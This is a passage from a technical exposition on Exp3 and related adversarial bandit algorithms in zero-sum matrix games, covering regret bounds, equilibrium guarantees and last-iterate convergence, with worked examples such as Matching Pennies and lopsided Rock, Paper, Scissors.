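and the average regret ends at or below γ. The same change lowers the tuned bound on expected regret from 2.63√(TK ln K) to 2√(TK ln K), with γ = √(K ln K/T).

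The difference matters for the large values of γ that search programs use. With γ = 0.8, as in Oshi-Zumo, the sharper limit is 0.8, while (e − 1)γ is 1.37, which guarantees nothing because average regret cannot exceed 1.

There is little room to improve on γ as a bound on the long-run average regret. If one of the K actions always earns 1 and the others always earn 0, exploration alone makes the player choose a bad action in a fraction γ(K − 1)/K of the rounds. The long-run average regret is then at least about 0.67γ with three actions and 0.98γ with 50.

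### Guarantees for a run of fixed length

The limit argument is less useful when T is fixed and γ is tuned to it, because a small γ allows large errors. With three actions and a million rounds, a single estimate can reach almost 2,200. The variance of each error can be nearly as large, so the total error over the run can have a standard deviation of up to about 46,500, ten times the bound on the expected regret. Auer and colleagues note more generally that although the expected regret is of order √T, the regret in a single run might be as large as T^(3/4).

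Their remedy is Exp3.P, whose extra term β/σ(a) is largest for the actions with the noisiest estimates. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that with probability at least 1 − δ, no action's true total exceeds its raised estimate by more than ln(K/δ)/β. The player is therefore unlikely to underrate the best action by much. A larger β gives better protection but adds a bias of up to βTK to the regret bound. With β = √(ln(K/δ)/(TK)) and suitable values of η and γ, they prove that

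R ≤ 5.15 √(TK ln(K/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ.

Exp3-IX, with its deliberately low loss estimates, achieves a similar result. Neu lists a bound of 2√2 · √(TK ln(K/δ)) when the programmer chooses δ in advance. For three actions, a million rounds and 99% probability, the bounds are:

| Algorithm and source | Regret, at most | Per round |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3.P, Auer and colleagues | 40,100 | 0.040 |
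| Exp3.P, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi | 21,300 | 0.021 |
| Exp3-IX, Neu | 11,700 | 0.012 |

These figures reflect better proofs as well as better algorithms, since the first two rows concern essentially the same method.

Neu also proves a bound for settings that do not depend on δ. With η = √(2 ln K/(KT)) and the constant in the estimator equal to η/2, the regret of Exp3-IX is at most

2√(2KT ln K) + (√(2KT/ln K) + 1) · ln(2/δ)

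with probability at least 1 − δ, for every δ at once. In the example, this is about 17,500. The corresponding bound for Exp3.P is about 17,000, lower than its figure in the table because the constant 5.15 there is generous. With three actions, the two algorithms' guarantees are therefore about equally good. With 50 actions, Exp3-IX has the advantage, at about 66,000 against 88,000.

A bound that holds for every δ also limits the expected regret in the strong sense. Averaging over all possible levels of bad luck, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi obtain

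E[R] ≤ 5.15 √(TK ln K) + √(TK/ln K)

for Exp3.P, even if the opponent reacts. This is about 11,000 in the example, a little more than twice the 4,800 that Exp3 guarantees in the weak sense.

### Reaching ε = 0 in phases

The phased schedule described earlier gives Exp3 full Hannan consistency if the player restarts it with a smaller γ in each phase and the phases grow fast enough.

The regret of the whole run is at most the sum of the phases' regrets, because in each phase the best action for the whole run earns no more than the best action for that phase.

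Suppose γ starts at 1 for 1,000 rounds and then halves in each phase, while the phases become four times as long:

| Phase | γ | Rounds | γ × rounds | Average γ so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 2 | ½ | 4,000 | 2,000 | 0.60 |
| 3 | ¼ | 16,000 | 4,000 | 0.33 |
| 4 | ⅛ | 64,000 | 8,000 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 256,000 | 16,000 | 0.09 |

Each further phase roughly halves the average, so it tends to 0. After ten phases it is about 0.003, but those phases take about 350 million rounds.

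The phases must also be long enough to keep the average regret from two other sources small. The first is restarting, which discards what the player has learned and can add as much as (K ln K)/γ to the regret. In this schedule, that amount doubles from one phase to the next while the phase length quadruples, so its contribution to the phase's average regret halves. With three actions, restarting adds only about 100 to the regret over the first five phases. The second source is random error in the estimated totals. Its standard deviation is of order √(K · rounds/γ), which grows by a factor of √8 ≈ 2.8 per phase, again more slowly than the phase length. Each phase must also be long compared with the time the next one needs to settle down, or the average regret would rise again after every restart.

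Auer and colleagues give two algorithms that run in phases. Exp3.1 halves γ from one phase to the next and ends a phase when some action's estimated total payoff gets close to a limit, which quadruples each time. It needs no forecast of T, but its bound on expected regret has a leading constant of about 10.5, compared with 2.63 for Exp3. Exp3.P.1 restarts Exp3.P in phases that double in length, with a smaller allowed failure probability δ in each. These probabilities add up to no more than the chosen total, and Auer and colleagues prove that the algorithm is Hannan consistent even when the player sees only its own payoffs.

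The tuned search programs described earlier run plain Exp3 with a constant γ between 0.1 and 0.8, so in a single matrix game they are guaranteed to be γ-Hannan consistent.

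## From low regret to Nash equilibrium in a matrix game

If both players of a zero-sum matrix game have low average regret, their average play is close to a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short and does not depend on how the players choose their actions, so it covers Exp3, regret matching and any other rule with low regret. For Exp3 with constant exploration, though, it guarantees only an approximate equilibrium, which is weaker than the common claim that two Exp3 players "converge to a Nash equilibrium".

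### Adding the two regrets

The result requires a two-player zero-sum game with payoffs in a bounded range, here 0 to 1. It also requires each player's average regret to be at most ε in the actual run. It applies to the players' average behavior over the whole run, not to their behavior in the last round.

After T rounds, let σ̂₁(i) be the share of rounds in which player 1 chose row i, and σ̂₂(j) the share in which player 2 chose column j. These shares are the players' empirical frequencies. Let g be player 1's average payoff, so player 2's is 1 − g.

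If player 1 had played row i in every round, the average payoff would have been

(1/T) · Σₜ a(i, jₜ) = Σⱼ σ̂₂(j) · a(i, j),

where jₜ is player 2's column in round t. The order of player 2's moves makes no difference, only how often each column came up. The right-hand side is the payoff of row i against the mixed strategy σ̂₂, so the best row in hindsight is a best response to σ̂₂. Writing "br" for a best response, player 1's average regret is

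r₁ = u(br, σ̂₂) − g.

In the same way, player 2's best column in hindsight would have held player 1 to u(σ̂₁, br), which gives

r₂ = (1 − u(σ̂₁, br)) − (1 − g) = g − u(σ̂₁, br).

Adding the two regrets cancels g:

r₁ + r₂ = u(br, σ̂₂) − u(σ̂₁, br).

The right-hand side is the sum of the two strategies' exploitabilities, which is the total the players could gain by each deviating alone from the pair (σ̂₁, σ̂₂). If both regrets are at most ε, this total is at most 2ε. Neither gain can be negative, so neither player can gain more than 2ε, and the frequencies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium.

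We can check this with the two rounds of lopsided Rock, Paper, Scissors from earlier. Player 1's total regret was −0.25 and player 2's was 1, so the averages are −0.125 and 0.5, which add up to 0.375. Player 1 chose rock and paper once each, and player 2 chose rock and scissors once each. The best reply to player 2's mixture is rock, which earns 0.75. The best reply to player 1's mixture is paper, which holds player 1 to 0.375. The difference between these two payoffs is 0.375, the same as the sum of the average regrets.

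The two regrets also bound the average payoff g. Player 1 can always earn at least v against σ̂₂, so g is at least v − ε. By the same argument for player 2, g is at most v + ε.

The algebra does not assume that the game has a value, so we can also use it to prove the minimax theorem. Suppose the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1 were greater than the highest payoff player 1 can guarantee. The right-hand side would then be at least as large as that gap in every run, but it tends to 0 when both players use rules with vanishing regret. The gap must therefore be 0. Blum and Mansour present a proof of this kind in their 2007 survey chapter on regret and equilibria.

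### Why some papers state 4ε

Lisý and colleagues assume the same regrets but conclude only that the players eventually reach a (4ε + δ)-equilibrium, for arbitrarily small δ > 0. Their proof bounds each player separately. In the long run, player 1's best response to σ̂₂ earns at most v + 2ε, and player 1 still earns at least v − 2ε when player 2 plays a best response to σ̂₁. If both bounds were reached at once, they would be 4ε apart, and one player might be able to gain the full 4ε by changing strategy.

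They show with an example that this last step is unavoidable if we know only the two separate limits. The matrix with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) has the properties they describe, and its value is 0.5. If both players always choose their first action, the payoff from each player's best response is only 0.1 away from the value, but player 2 can gain 0.2 by switching to the second column.

If both players have regret of at most ε, however, one strategy can be exploitable by 2ε only if the other is not exploitable at all. Suppose player 1's best response to σ̂₂ earns v + 2ε. Player 1's regret is at most ε, so g must be at least v + ε. Player 2's regret is also at most ε, so u(σ̂₁, br) must be at least v, and σ̂₁ is exactly optimal. The constant 4 is therefore correct but twice as large as necessary. Kovařík and Lisý still bound each strategy's exploitability separately in their later paper,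 and their bound for trees also gives 4ε when the tree has a single stage.

The constant 2 cannot be improved. Suppose two players play 40 rounds of Matching Pennies, where player 1 wins if the coins match. Both show heads in 13 rounds and both show tails in 9. Player 1 shows heads against tails in 7 rounds and tails against heads in 11. Player 1 wins 22 rounds and would have won 24 by always showing heads, so player 1's average regret is 0.05. Player 2 wins 18 and would have won 20 by always showing either side, so player 2's average regret is also 0.05. Player 1 showed heads with frequency 0.5 and player 2 with frequency 0.6. Against player 2's average strategy, player 1 earns 0.6 per round by always showing heads, but only 0.5 with player 1's own average strategy. The gain from switching is 0.1, exactly twice the average regret.

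### Frequencies and average probabilities

A search can return either how often it chose each action or the average probability it gave each action. According to Lisý and colleagues, earlier programs usually returned frequencies with Exp3 and average probabilities with regret matching. In the long run both give the same strategy.

This follows from the law of large numbers for martingales. An action's indicator in a round is 1 if the player chose it and 0 if not. Given everything that happened before the round, the indicator minus the probability of choosing the action has an expected value of zero. The running sum of these differences is therefore a martingale with steps of size at most 1. Their average, which is the action's frequency minus its average probability, thus tends to zero with probability 1.

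The variance of each step is at most ¼, so the gap has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√T). This bound is 0.005 after 10,000 rounds and 0.0005 after a million. The choice matters more at nodes with few visits. An action with probability 0.02 has a 13% chance of never being played in 100 visits, and its frequency is then 0 while its average probability is still 0.02.

### What constant exploration leaves behind

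*Active Evaluation of General Agents* states the usual result that the average strategies of two adversarial bandit algorithms in self-play converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, with an approximation error that falls to 0 over time. This holds for algorithms whose average regret falls to zero. But Exp3 with a constant γ is only γ-Hannan consistent, so the algebra above gives a 2γ-Nash equilibrium in the long run. For γ = 0.1, this is a 0.2-Nash equilibrium, and more rounds do not reduce the 0.2.

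A better proof could not remove the remaining error entirely, because Exp3's exploration causes some of it. In the two-by-two game where the UCT players became synchronized, the payoffs on the scale from 0 to 1 are ½ and 1 in row a, and 0 and ½ in row b. Row a earns ½ more than row b against either column. The gap between Player 1's estimated totals for the two rows therefore grows by ½ a round on average, and the exponential part of the strategy soon gives b almost no weight. But the exploration term keeps b's probability at γ/2 or more in every round, so its average probability is also at least γ/2.

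With γ = 0.1, player 1 ends up playing b in 5% of rounds. Against column A, player 1 therefore loses an average of 0.025 per round, or γ/4 in general. Player 2 loses the same amount by playing column B, so the total error settles at γ/2. This is a quarter of the theorem's bound of 2γ, but it is also proportional to γ.

Lisý and colleagues observed such a floor in two small two-stage games, chosen as especially hard for regret matching. With γ = 0.05, the exploitability of regret matching levelled off at 0.0119 in one game and 0.0367 in the other. These are exactly the exploitabilities of the optimal strategy with 5% uniform exploration mixed in. Exp3 seemed to be converging to the same values, although in one game it had not reached the value after a million iterations.

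Removing the exploration from the final strategy can eliminate this kind of error, but exact convergence of the average play itself requires γ to shrink. If γ falls slowly enough for Exp3 to keep learning, as in the phased schedule described earlier, both average regrets tend to zero and so does the total error. *When Routes Run Out* (2026), a study of routing in quantum networks under attack, uses a schedule of this type. *When Routes Run Out* (2026) has both players run Exp3 with

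ηₜ = √(ln K / (K(t + 10,000))) and γₜ = Kηₜ,

with γₜ capped at 0.2. With ten actions, γ starts at 0.048 and falls to 0.0048 after a million rounds. The paper judges the result by the players' frequencies and by the same total error as above.

Kovařík and Lisý point out that the average strategy approaches the set of Nash equilibria, and that the nearest one may change as the run continues. When a game has several equilibria, "converges to a Nash equilibrium" can therefore mislead, even with a shrinking γ. In a game with two identical rows, for example, player 1 can shift weight between them forever without becoming exploitable.

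### When a premise fails

If only player 1 has low regret, player 1 still earns at least v − ε on average, whatever player 2 does. Auer and colleagues use this to show that an Exp3 player's average payoff approaches the value of an unknown matrix game at a rate of 1/√T. But player 1's strategy need not be close to equilibrium. O'Donoghue and colleagues consider Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Exp3 learns to play rock almost all the time because it is the most profitable reply, but an opponent who switched to paper would beat this strategy nearly every round.

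Some opponents have low regret without running a learning algorithm. An opponent who knows player 1's current probabilities and best-responds to them in every round does at least as well on average as any fixed column would, and so has no regret apart from random fluctuations. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that Exp3 slowly approached the equilibrium of Rock, Paper, Scissors against such an opponent.

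**The game is not zero-sum.** Suppose each player chooses between two restaurants. If both go to the first, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets ½. If both go to the second, they get ½ and 1, and if they go to different restaurants, both get 0. If they alternate between the restaurants and always meet, each earns 0.75 on average. Going to the same restaurant every time would have earned either player at most 0.5, so both regrets are negative. Each player visits each restaurant half the time, but these frequencies are not a Nash equilibrium. If both players chose independently with these frequencies, each would earn 0.375 on average, and either could raise this to 0.5 by always going to their preferred restaurant.

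The proof fails here because the payoffs no longer cancel. The players' average payoffs in the run add up to 1.5, but independent play with the same frequencies would give them a total of 0.75. In a zero-sum game, both totals are always zero.

Low regret in such games still gives a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over joint actions in which neither player would do better by committing in advance to a single action. An example is a distribution where both players go to the first restaurant half the time and both go to the second the other half. MIT's lecture notes prove that low regret gives a coarse correlated equilibrium for any number of players, but derive the Nash result only for two-player zero-sum games.

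Even in zero-sum games, low regret guarantees convergence to a Nash equilibrium only for each player's own action frequencies. *Learning in Matching Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) states the result for the joint distribution of play, which strictly need not converge to one. If both players of plain Rock, Paper, Scissors cycle through the three actions in step, neither has any regret and each plays every action a third of the time, as in equilibrium. But they tie every round, whereas players choosing independently with those frequencies would tie in only a third of rounds.

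**There are more than two players.** Being zero-sum does not help here. Adding a player who has only one action and pays the other two their winnings turns the restaurant game into a three-player zero-sum game. The added player never has any regret, and the other two behave exactly as before.

**Payoffs are unbounded.** Adding the two regrets works on any scale, but Exp3's regret bound requires payoffs between 0 and 1. Other payoffs must be rescaled to fit, and the error, measured in the original units, grows with their original range. In the lopsided Rock, Paper, Scissors, whose payoffs span 100 points, the long-run guarantee of 0.2 for γ = 0.1 corresponds to 20 points.

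**The regret is low only on average over many runs.** In the coin-tossing game from the previous section, player 2 plays columns 2 and 3 about equally often across all runs, which is optimal. But in any single run, player 2 almost always plays just one of them, and player 1 could exploit this to win nearly every round. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* therefore applies the sum of the two pseudo-regrets to the expected average strategies. A program that searches only once needs the version of this result that uses realised regret.

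If the program uses the last round's probabilities instead of the average, the theorem gives no guarantee, because the strategies can keep changing from round to round even when regret over the run is low.

### A test on the lopsided Rock, Paper, Scissors

Bošanský and colleagues ran Exp3, regret matching and UCT on the lopsided game for 100 million iterations each and measured the exploitability of their strategies at regular intervals. They tested Exp3 with γ = 0.001, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and smaller values gave better final results. Both Exp3 and regret matching reached strategies with low exploitability, and regret matching seemed to do so slightly faster.

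The theory explains both the effect of γ and the need for such a long run. The table gives three figures for each value of γ. The first is the upper bound on the two players' total error in the long run, 2γ, converted to points. The second is the smallest total error possible when both players give each action a probability of at least γ/3. The third is the number of rounds it takes for the learning term in the regret bound, (K ln K)/(γT) per round, to fall to γ.

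| γ | Total error, at most (points) | Total error, at least (points) | Rounds until the learning cost falls to γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 5.2 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 0.2 | 82 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0 | 330 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0 | 1,300 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0 | 3,300,000 |

The lower limit exists because a large γ makes Exp3 play rock too often. With γ = 0.5, the best available strategy is about (0.167, 0.521, 0.313), which loses 2.6 points a round to paper. When γ is 0.1 or less, exploration does not rule out the exact equilibrium, but Exp3's guarantee still allows an error of up to 2γ.

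For γ = 0.5, the guarantee rules nothing out, since no pair of strategies can have a total error above 100 points. For γ = 0.001, the guarantee is strong but applies only after millions of rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the exponents are only about 0.17, so Exp3 is still playing almost uniformly. A comparison at that point would favor a larger γ.

For UCT, Bošanský and colleagues tried five values of the constant C between 0 and 2. When the rule was fully deterministic, the error stayed between 0.5 and 0.8. When they let it choose at random among actions whose scores were within 0.01 of the best, the error fell at least tenfold, to between 0.01 and 0.05. This means that much of the deterministic version's error came from the players' choices being synchronized. The low error was observed in only this one game and may not carry over to others, because UCT lacks the regret guarantee that the theorem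 requires.

### How fast the average improves

If the players have m and n actions and tune γ to a known number of rounds T, the regret bound of Auer and colleagues limits the total error of the expected average strategies to

2.63 · (√(m ln m) + √(n ln n)) / √T.

With three actions per player, this is 0.096 after 10,000 rounds and 0.0096 after a million. The second figure is just under one point in the lopsided game. For a guarantee about a single run, both players can use Exp3-IX. Its bound for a million rounds holds with 99% probability for each player, so the total error is at most about 0.023 with at least 98% probability.

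No algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in every game if each player sees only its own payoffs. Shinji Ito, Haipeng Luo and their co-authors show in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* that faster convergence is possible in some games. They let both players use Tsallis-INF, one of the rules that replace Exp3's exponential with a power function. If the equilibrium strategies with the most actions use k₁ and k₂ of them, each player's regret is at most of order

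√(T(k₁ + k₂ − 2)) + c · log T,

where c is larger when the unused actions are nearly as good as the used ones. If the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure, k₁ and k₂ are both 1, the square root disappears, and the total error falls at a rate of (log T)/T. This applies to the two-by-two game with the dominated actions. In the lopsided Rock, Paper, Scissors, all three actions are in use, so k₁ + k₂ − 2 = 4 and the error still falls at 1/√T.

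Other algorithms, such as the upper-confidence method of O'Donoghue and colleagues, also use the opponent's actions. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) uses the same information in an algorithm called Optimistic Payoff Balancing, which repeatedly estimates the equilibrium and adjusts its strategy whenever it can gain from the opponent's choice of columns.

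| Algorithm | What the player sees | What the bound measures | Rate per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | Own payoff | Total error of the average strategies | √((m + n)/T), up to logarithms |
| Tsallis-INF | Own payoff | Total error of the average strategies | 1/√T, or (log T)/T with a single, pure equilibrium |
| Upper confidence bounds for matrix games | Payoff and opponent's action | Shortfall from the value | √(mn/T), up to logarithms |
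| Optimistic Payoff Balancing | Payoff and opponent's action | Shortfall from the value | (log T)²/T, with a constant that depends on the game |

The last two bounds hold against any opponent, but they limit Nash regret, which is measured against the value of the game, v, instead of the best action in hindsight. That action always earns at least v on average, so low ordinary regret implies low Nash regret. The converse is false, and average play can be far from equilibrium even when both players have low Nash regret. For instance, the two UCT players in the lopsided game had no Nash regret once they synchronized, but their action frequencies were easy to exploit.

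O'Donoghue and colleagues conjectured that no algorithm can achieve logarithmic Nash regret in every fixed game against every opponent. Zhang comes within one logarithmic factor of that rate. This requires seeing the opponent's actions, because without them Nash regret must grow like √T even in some families of two-by-two games. Exp3's rate is therefore close to the best possible for the information it uses.

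Self-play can also converge much faster when the players get more feedback. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim designed an algorithm whose average regret falls like (ln T)/T when both players use it, and like 1/√T against an adversary. They also proved that no method in which the players learn separately can achieve a faster rate than 1/T if they start without knowing the payoffs. Their algorithm needs the expected payoff of every action after each round, which a single simulation in a tree search does not provide.

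Two results from 2026 concern the strategies used in individual rounds. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) shows that in games with a unique equilibrium, the expected sum of the strategies' errors over all rounds is at most of order √T, or log T if the equilibrium is pure. This is a stronger type of guarantee than Exp3's, because the error of an average strategy is never larger than the average of the errors. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2026) prove that when players learn separately from their own payoffs, requiring their current strategies to converge slows the best possible rate from T^(−1/2) to T^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, this raises the error after a million rounds from 0.001 to about 0.03.

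## Why the average converges and the current strategy need not

When a search stops, it can return the current strategy, the average strategy, or the most-played action at a node. The current strategy is the set of probabilities that Exp3 would use next, and the average strategy is the mean of the probabilities it has used so far. Low regret brings only the average strategy close to equilibrium.

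The most-played action is a pure strategy, so it can be optimal only in games that have an optimal pure strategy. In the two-by-two game with dominated actions, it is optimal and better than the average strategy, which still includes exploratory moves. In the lopsided Rock, Paper, Scissors, the most-played action is paper, which always loses to scissors. The current strategy is harder to judge because its quality depends on when the search stops.

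### Circling in Matching Pennies

In Matching Pennies, player 1 wins if the coins match. Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads. To take luck out of the example, suppose both players see the exact expected payoff of each action after every round. They use exponential weights with a learning rate of η = 1 and no exploration.

Heads earns player 1 an average of q and tails earns 1 − q. Player 1's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), therefore rise by η(2q − 1) each round. Player 2 wants the coins to differ, so player 2's log-odds fall by η(2p − 1). Starting from p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, play goes through these steps:

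1. In round 1, player 1 has no reason to change, because player 2 shows both sides equally often. Player 2 earns 0.2 more with tails than with heads, so q falls to 0.45.
2. In round 2, tails has become slightly better for player 1, so p falls to 0.58. Since p was still above ½, q falls further, to 0.40.
3. By round 5, p has dropped below ½. Heads is now better for player 2, and q starts to rise.
4. By round 8, q has passed ½, so player 1 turns back towards heads as well.

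The players keep chasing each other in this way, and each lap is wider than the one before:

| Round | p, current | p, average so far | q, current | q, average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 12 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| 19 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 24 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
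| 29 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 35 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

In this game the total error of a pair of strategies is |p − ½| + |q − ½|. After round 35, the error is 0.50 for the current strategies and 0.08 for the averages. If each player always played their more frequent action, both would play heads, and the total error would be 1, the maximum.

The outward movement follows from a short calculation. Let D₁ = −½ ln(4p(1 − p)), which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of player 1's strategy from the equilibrium. It is 0 at p = ½ and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. As a function of player 1's log-odds, D₁ is a convex curve with slope p − ½. A convex curve never lies below its tangent, so one round changes D₁ by at least

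(p − ½) · η(2q − 1) = 2η(p − ½)(q − ½).

The same argument for player 2 gives a change in D₂ of at least −2η(p − ½)(q − ½). The two bounds sum to zero, so D₁ + D₂ never falls, and it rises in every round unless both players are exactly at ½. A smaller learning rate slows the spiral but does not stop it, because the curvature would stop mattering, and the players would follow a closed loop, only if the steps were infinitely small. With η = 0.05, a lap near the centre takes about 250 rounds and ends about 8% further out.

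The averages behave differently because the updates add up. Summing player 1's changes over T rounds gives

average of q − ½ = (final log-odds of player 1 − initial log-odds) / (2ηT).

Player 2's average can stay away from ½ only if player 1's log-odds grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. They grow more slowly because the second half of each lap reverses most of the change from the first. With η = 1, the extremes of the log-odds grow roughly like √(2T) in the long run, and the largest gap between either player's average and ½ is about 0.07 around round 35, 0.02 after 1,000 rounds and 0.007 after 10,000. By round 10,000, a lap takes about 560 rounds, and each player shows the same side almost every time for nearly half of it.

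### What sampled payoffs add

With exact payoffs, two players who start at the equilibrium stay there, but two Exp3 players leave it in the first round. In Matching Pennies, one player wins each round and receives a payoff of 1, which Exp3 divides by σ, the probability with which the winner chose that action. This moves the log-odds of the exponential part of the winner's strategy by η/σ, which is more than η.

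With γ = 0.1 and two actions, η is 0.05. At the equilibrium, a win moves the log-odds by 0.1 and the probability of heads by about 0.022. Over 100 rounds, these moves give the log-odds a standard deviation of about 0.7, enough to take the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.65 or 0.35.

The current strategy of such a player cannot converge. If it converged to a probability strictly between the exploration bounds of 0.05 and 0.95, the changes in the log-odds would have to shrink to zero. But every win changes the log-odds by at least 0.05, and the regret guarantee ensures that the player keeps winning. If the strategy converged to one of the bounds, the average strategy would converge to the same bound, and the total error of the averages would be at least 0.45, but the guarantee for γ = 0.1 limits this error to at most 0.2 in the long run.

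Exploration does not move the players back toward equilibrium either. In Matching Pennies it multiplies the expected drift of both players' log-odds by 1 − γ, so the two terms in the calculation above still cancel on average. Because D₁ and D₂ are convex, noise in the estimates increases their sum further.

### Which theorems cover Exp3

Several papers prove that current strategies fail to converge, but they assume different algorithms and feedback. The divergence calculation above is a special case of the approach in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018), which proves that the Kullback–Leibler divergence never decreases. The result covers multiplicative weights, the family of exponential rules that includes Hedge, in zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action. It assumes that each player can respond to the opponent's exact mixed strategy,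 so it does not cover Exp3.

*Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) covers the same family in two-player games whose only equilibrium is fully mixed. If the learning rate is small enough, at least two of the probabilities oscillate forever, each rising above some fixed level infinitely often and also falling below every positive level.

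*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) analyzes players who sample their actions and use a fixed learning rate, as in Exp3 with constant γ. The players' strategies move away from the equilibria, and in the limit they use pure strategies with probability 1. However, these players see what every action would have earned against the opponent's sampled action. An Exp3 player sees only the payoff of the action it played, and it also explores, so this theorem does not cover Exp3 either.

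*On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning* (Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai, 2020) describes a broader conflict between low regret and convergence. It considers two-by-two games with a single, fully mixed equilibrium and players whose regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, the best possible rate. To achieve that rate, a player must react strongly when the opponent's action frequencies shift by an amount on the order of 1/√T. But an opponent who randomizes with fixed probabilities produces shifts of that size by chance, so the player's strategy can keep changing even when the opponent's strategy is fixed.

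Matching Pennies shows how large the reaction is. Suppose player 2 tosses a fair coin for a million rounds. A typical deviation is 500 extra heads, which puts heads 1,000 points ahead of tails in player 1's totals. With a learning rate of 1/√T = 0.001, player 1's log-odds are then 1, so player 1 plays heads with probability 0.73 instead of the equilibrium 0.5, even though player 2 played the equilibrium strategy throughout.

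Muthukumar and colleagues prove that two such players cannot converge to the equilibrium with probability 1. The theorem assumes that each player chooses probabilities using only the opponent's action frequencies and responds to them monotonically. The result still holds if players give extra weight to the latest rounds. This technique, called optimism, does produce convergence when players see exact mixed strategies. Exp3 with constant γ meets neither main condition, because its totals depend on the player's own draws and its regret can grow in proportion to T.

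The closest match is *Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021), whose theorems cover players who see only their own payoffs. There, an equilibrium is stable if play that starts close enough to it stays close and converges to it, with a probability as near to 1 as desired. The paper shows that strict equilibria, in which each player has exactly one best response, are stable and that mixed equilibria are not, though the two results have different conditions.

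Mixed equilibria are unstable at any learning rate, provided that the payoff estimates for two of the equilibrium's actions differ noticeably with positive probability. Importance-weighted estimates meet this condition whenever the player receives a nonzero payoff, so the instability result applies to the exponential part of Exp3 with constant γ. The argument about wins in Matching Pennies is a simple case of this result.

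Strict equilibria are stable only if exploration decreases over time. If ηₜ is the learning rate and γₜ the exploration in round t, the sums of ηₜγₜ and ηₜ²/γₜ must both be finite, while the sum of ηₜ must be infinite. Constant values make the first sum infinite. Lowering γₜ over time does not meet these conditions in the standard form of Exp3, where ηₜ = γₜ/K, because ηₜ²/γₜ then equals ηₜ/K, and its sum is infinite whenever the sum of ηₜ is. The current strategy can still settle in an easy game, such as the two-by-two game with dominated actions, where player 1 ends up playing row a with probability close to 1 − γ/2.

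### Methods that make the current strategy converge

Researchers call convergence of the current strategy "last-iterate convergence". *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) gives the first method with a proven rate for it when players see only their own payoffs. The paper lists self-play between two Exp3 players as not convergent. Its method starts from Exp3-IX and adds εₜ ln σ(a) to the estimated loss of every action a, with εₜ = t^(−1/8). The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so the added term makes rare actions look better than they are. This pulls the strategy back towards an even mixture and damps the spiral.

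For any fixed strength ε, the altered game has a single equilibrium, and the players' strategies move toward it. As ε shrinks, that equilibrium approaches an equilibrium of the original game. ε must shrink slowly enough for the strategies to follow the moving equilibrium, which is part of the reason convergence is slow. The error of the current strategies falls like t^(−1/8) with high probability, or like t^(−1/6) in expectation with different settings.

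In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) make the average the current strategy: each player runs a learning algorithm in the background and plays the running average of its strategies. The algorithm needs the payoffs of its actions against the opponent's latest background strategy, which the opponent doesn't play. Because payoffs are linear, the player can recover them in round t by multiplying the payoffs against the opponent's latest average by t and subtracting t − 1 times the payoffs against the previous average. When payoffs are sampled, this subtraction magnifies the errors, so the players also need a procedure for estimating payoffs. The resulting convergence rate for the current strategies is t^(−1/5).

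Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026) achieve the best possible high-probability rate, t^(−1/4), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*. They replace the entropy term with a penalty of −Σ ln σ(a), which rises much more steeply as a probability approaches 0. This bounds the effect of a single importance-weighted payoff in every round, whereas the entropy term bounds it only on average. The guarantee holds at every round, and the number of rounds need not be chosen in advance. The constants in the proof are large, but the researchers expect reasonable ones in practice.

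Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, proves the same rate for games with several states. The proof assumes that, whatever fixed strategies the players use, the expected time to get from any state to any other is bounded. A game tree violates this assumption even if play restarts at the root, because a player who always goes left never reaches the positions on the right.

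### Why convergence of the current strategy costs more

The lower bound of t^(−1/4) from *The Harder Path* rests on a conflict between playing well and learning. Fiegel and colleagues use a pair of two-by-two games in which player 1 minimises the following average losses, where ε is either a small positive number or its negative:

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **top** | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| **bottom** | 1/3 | 2/3 |

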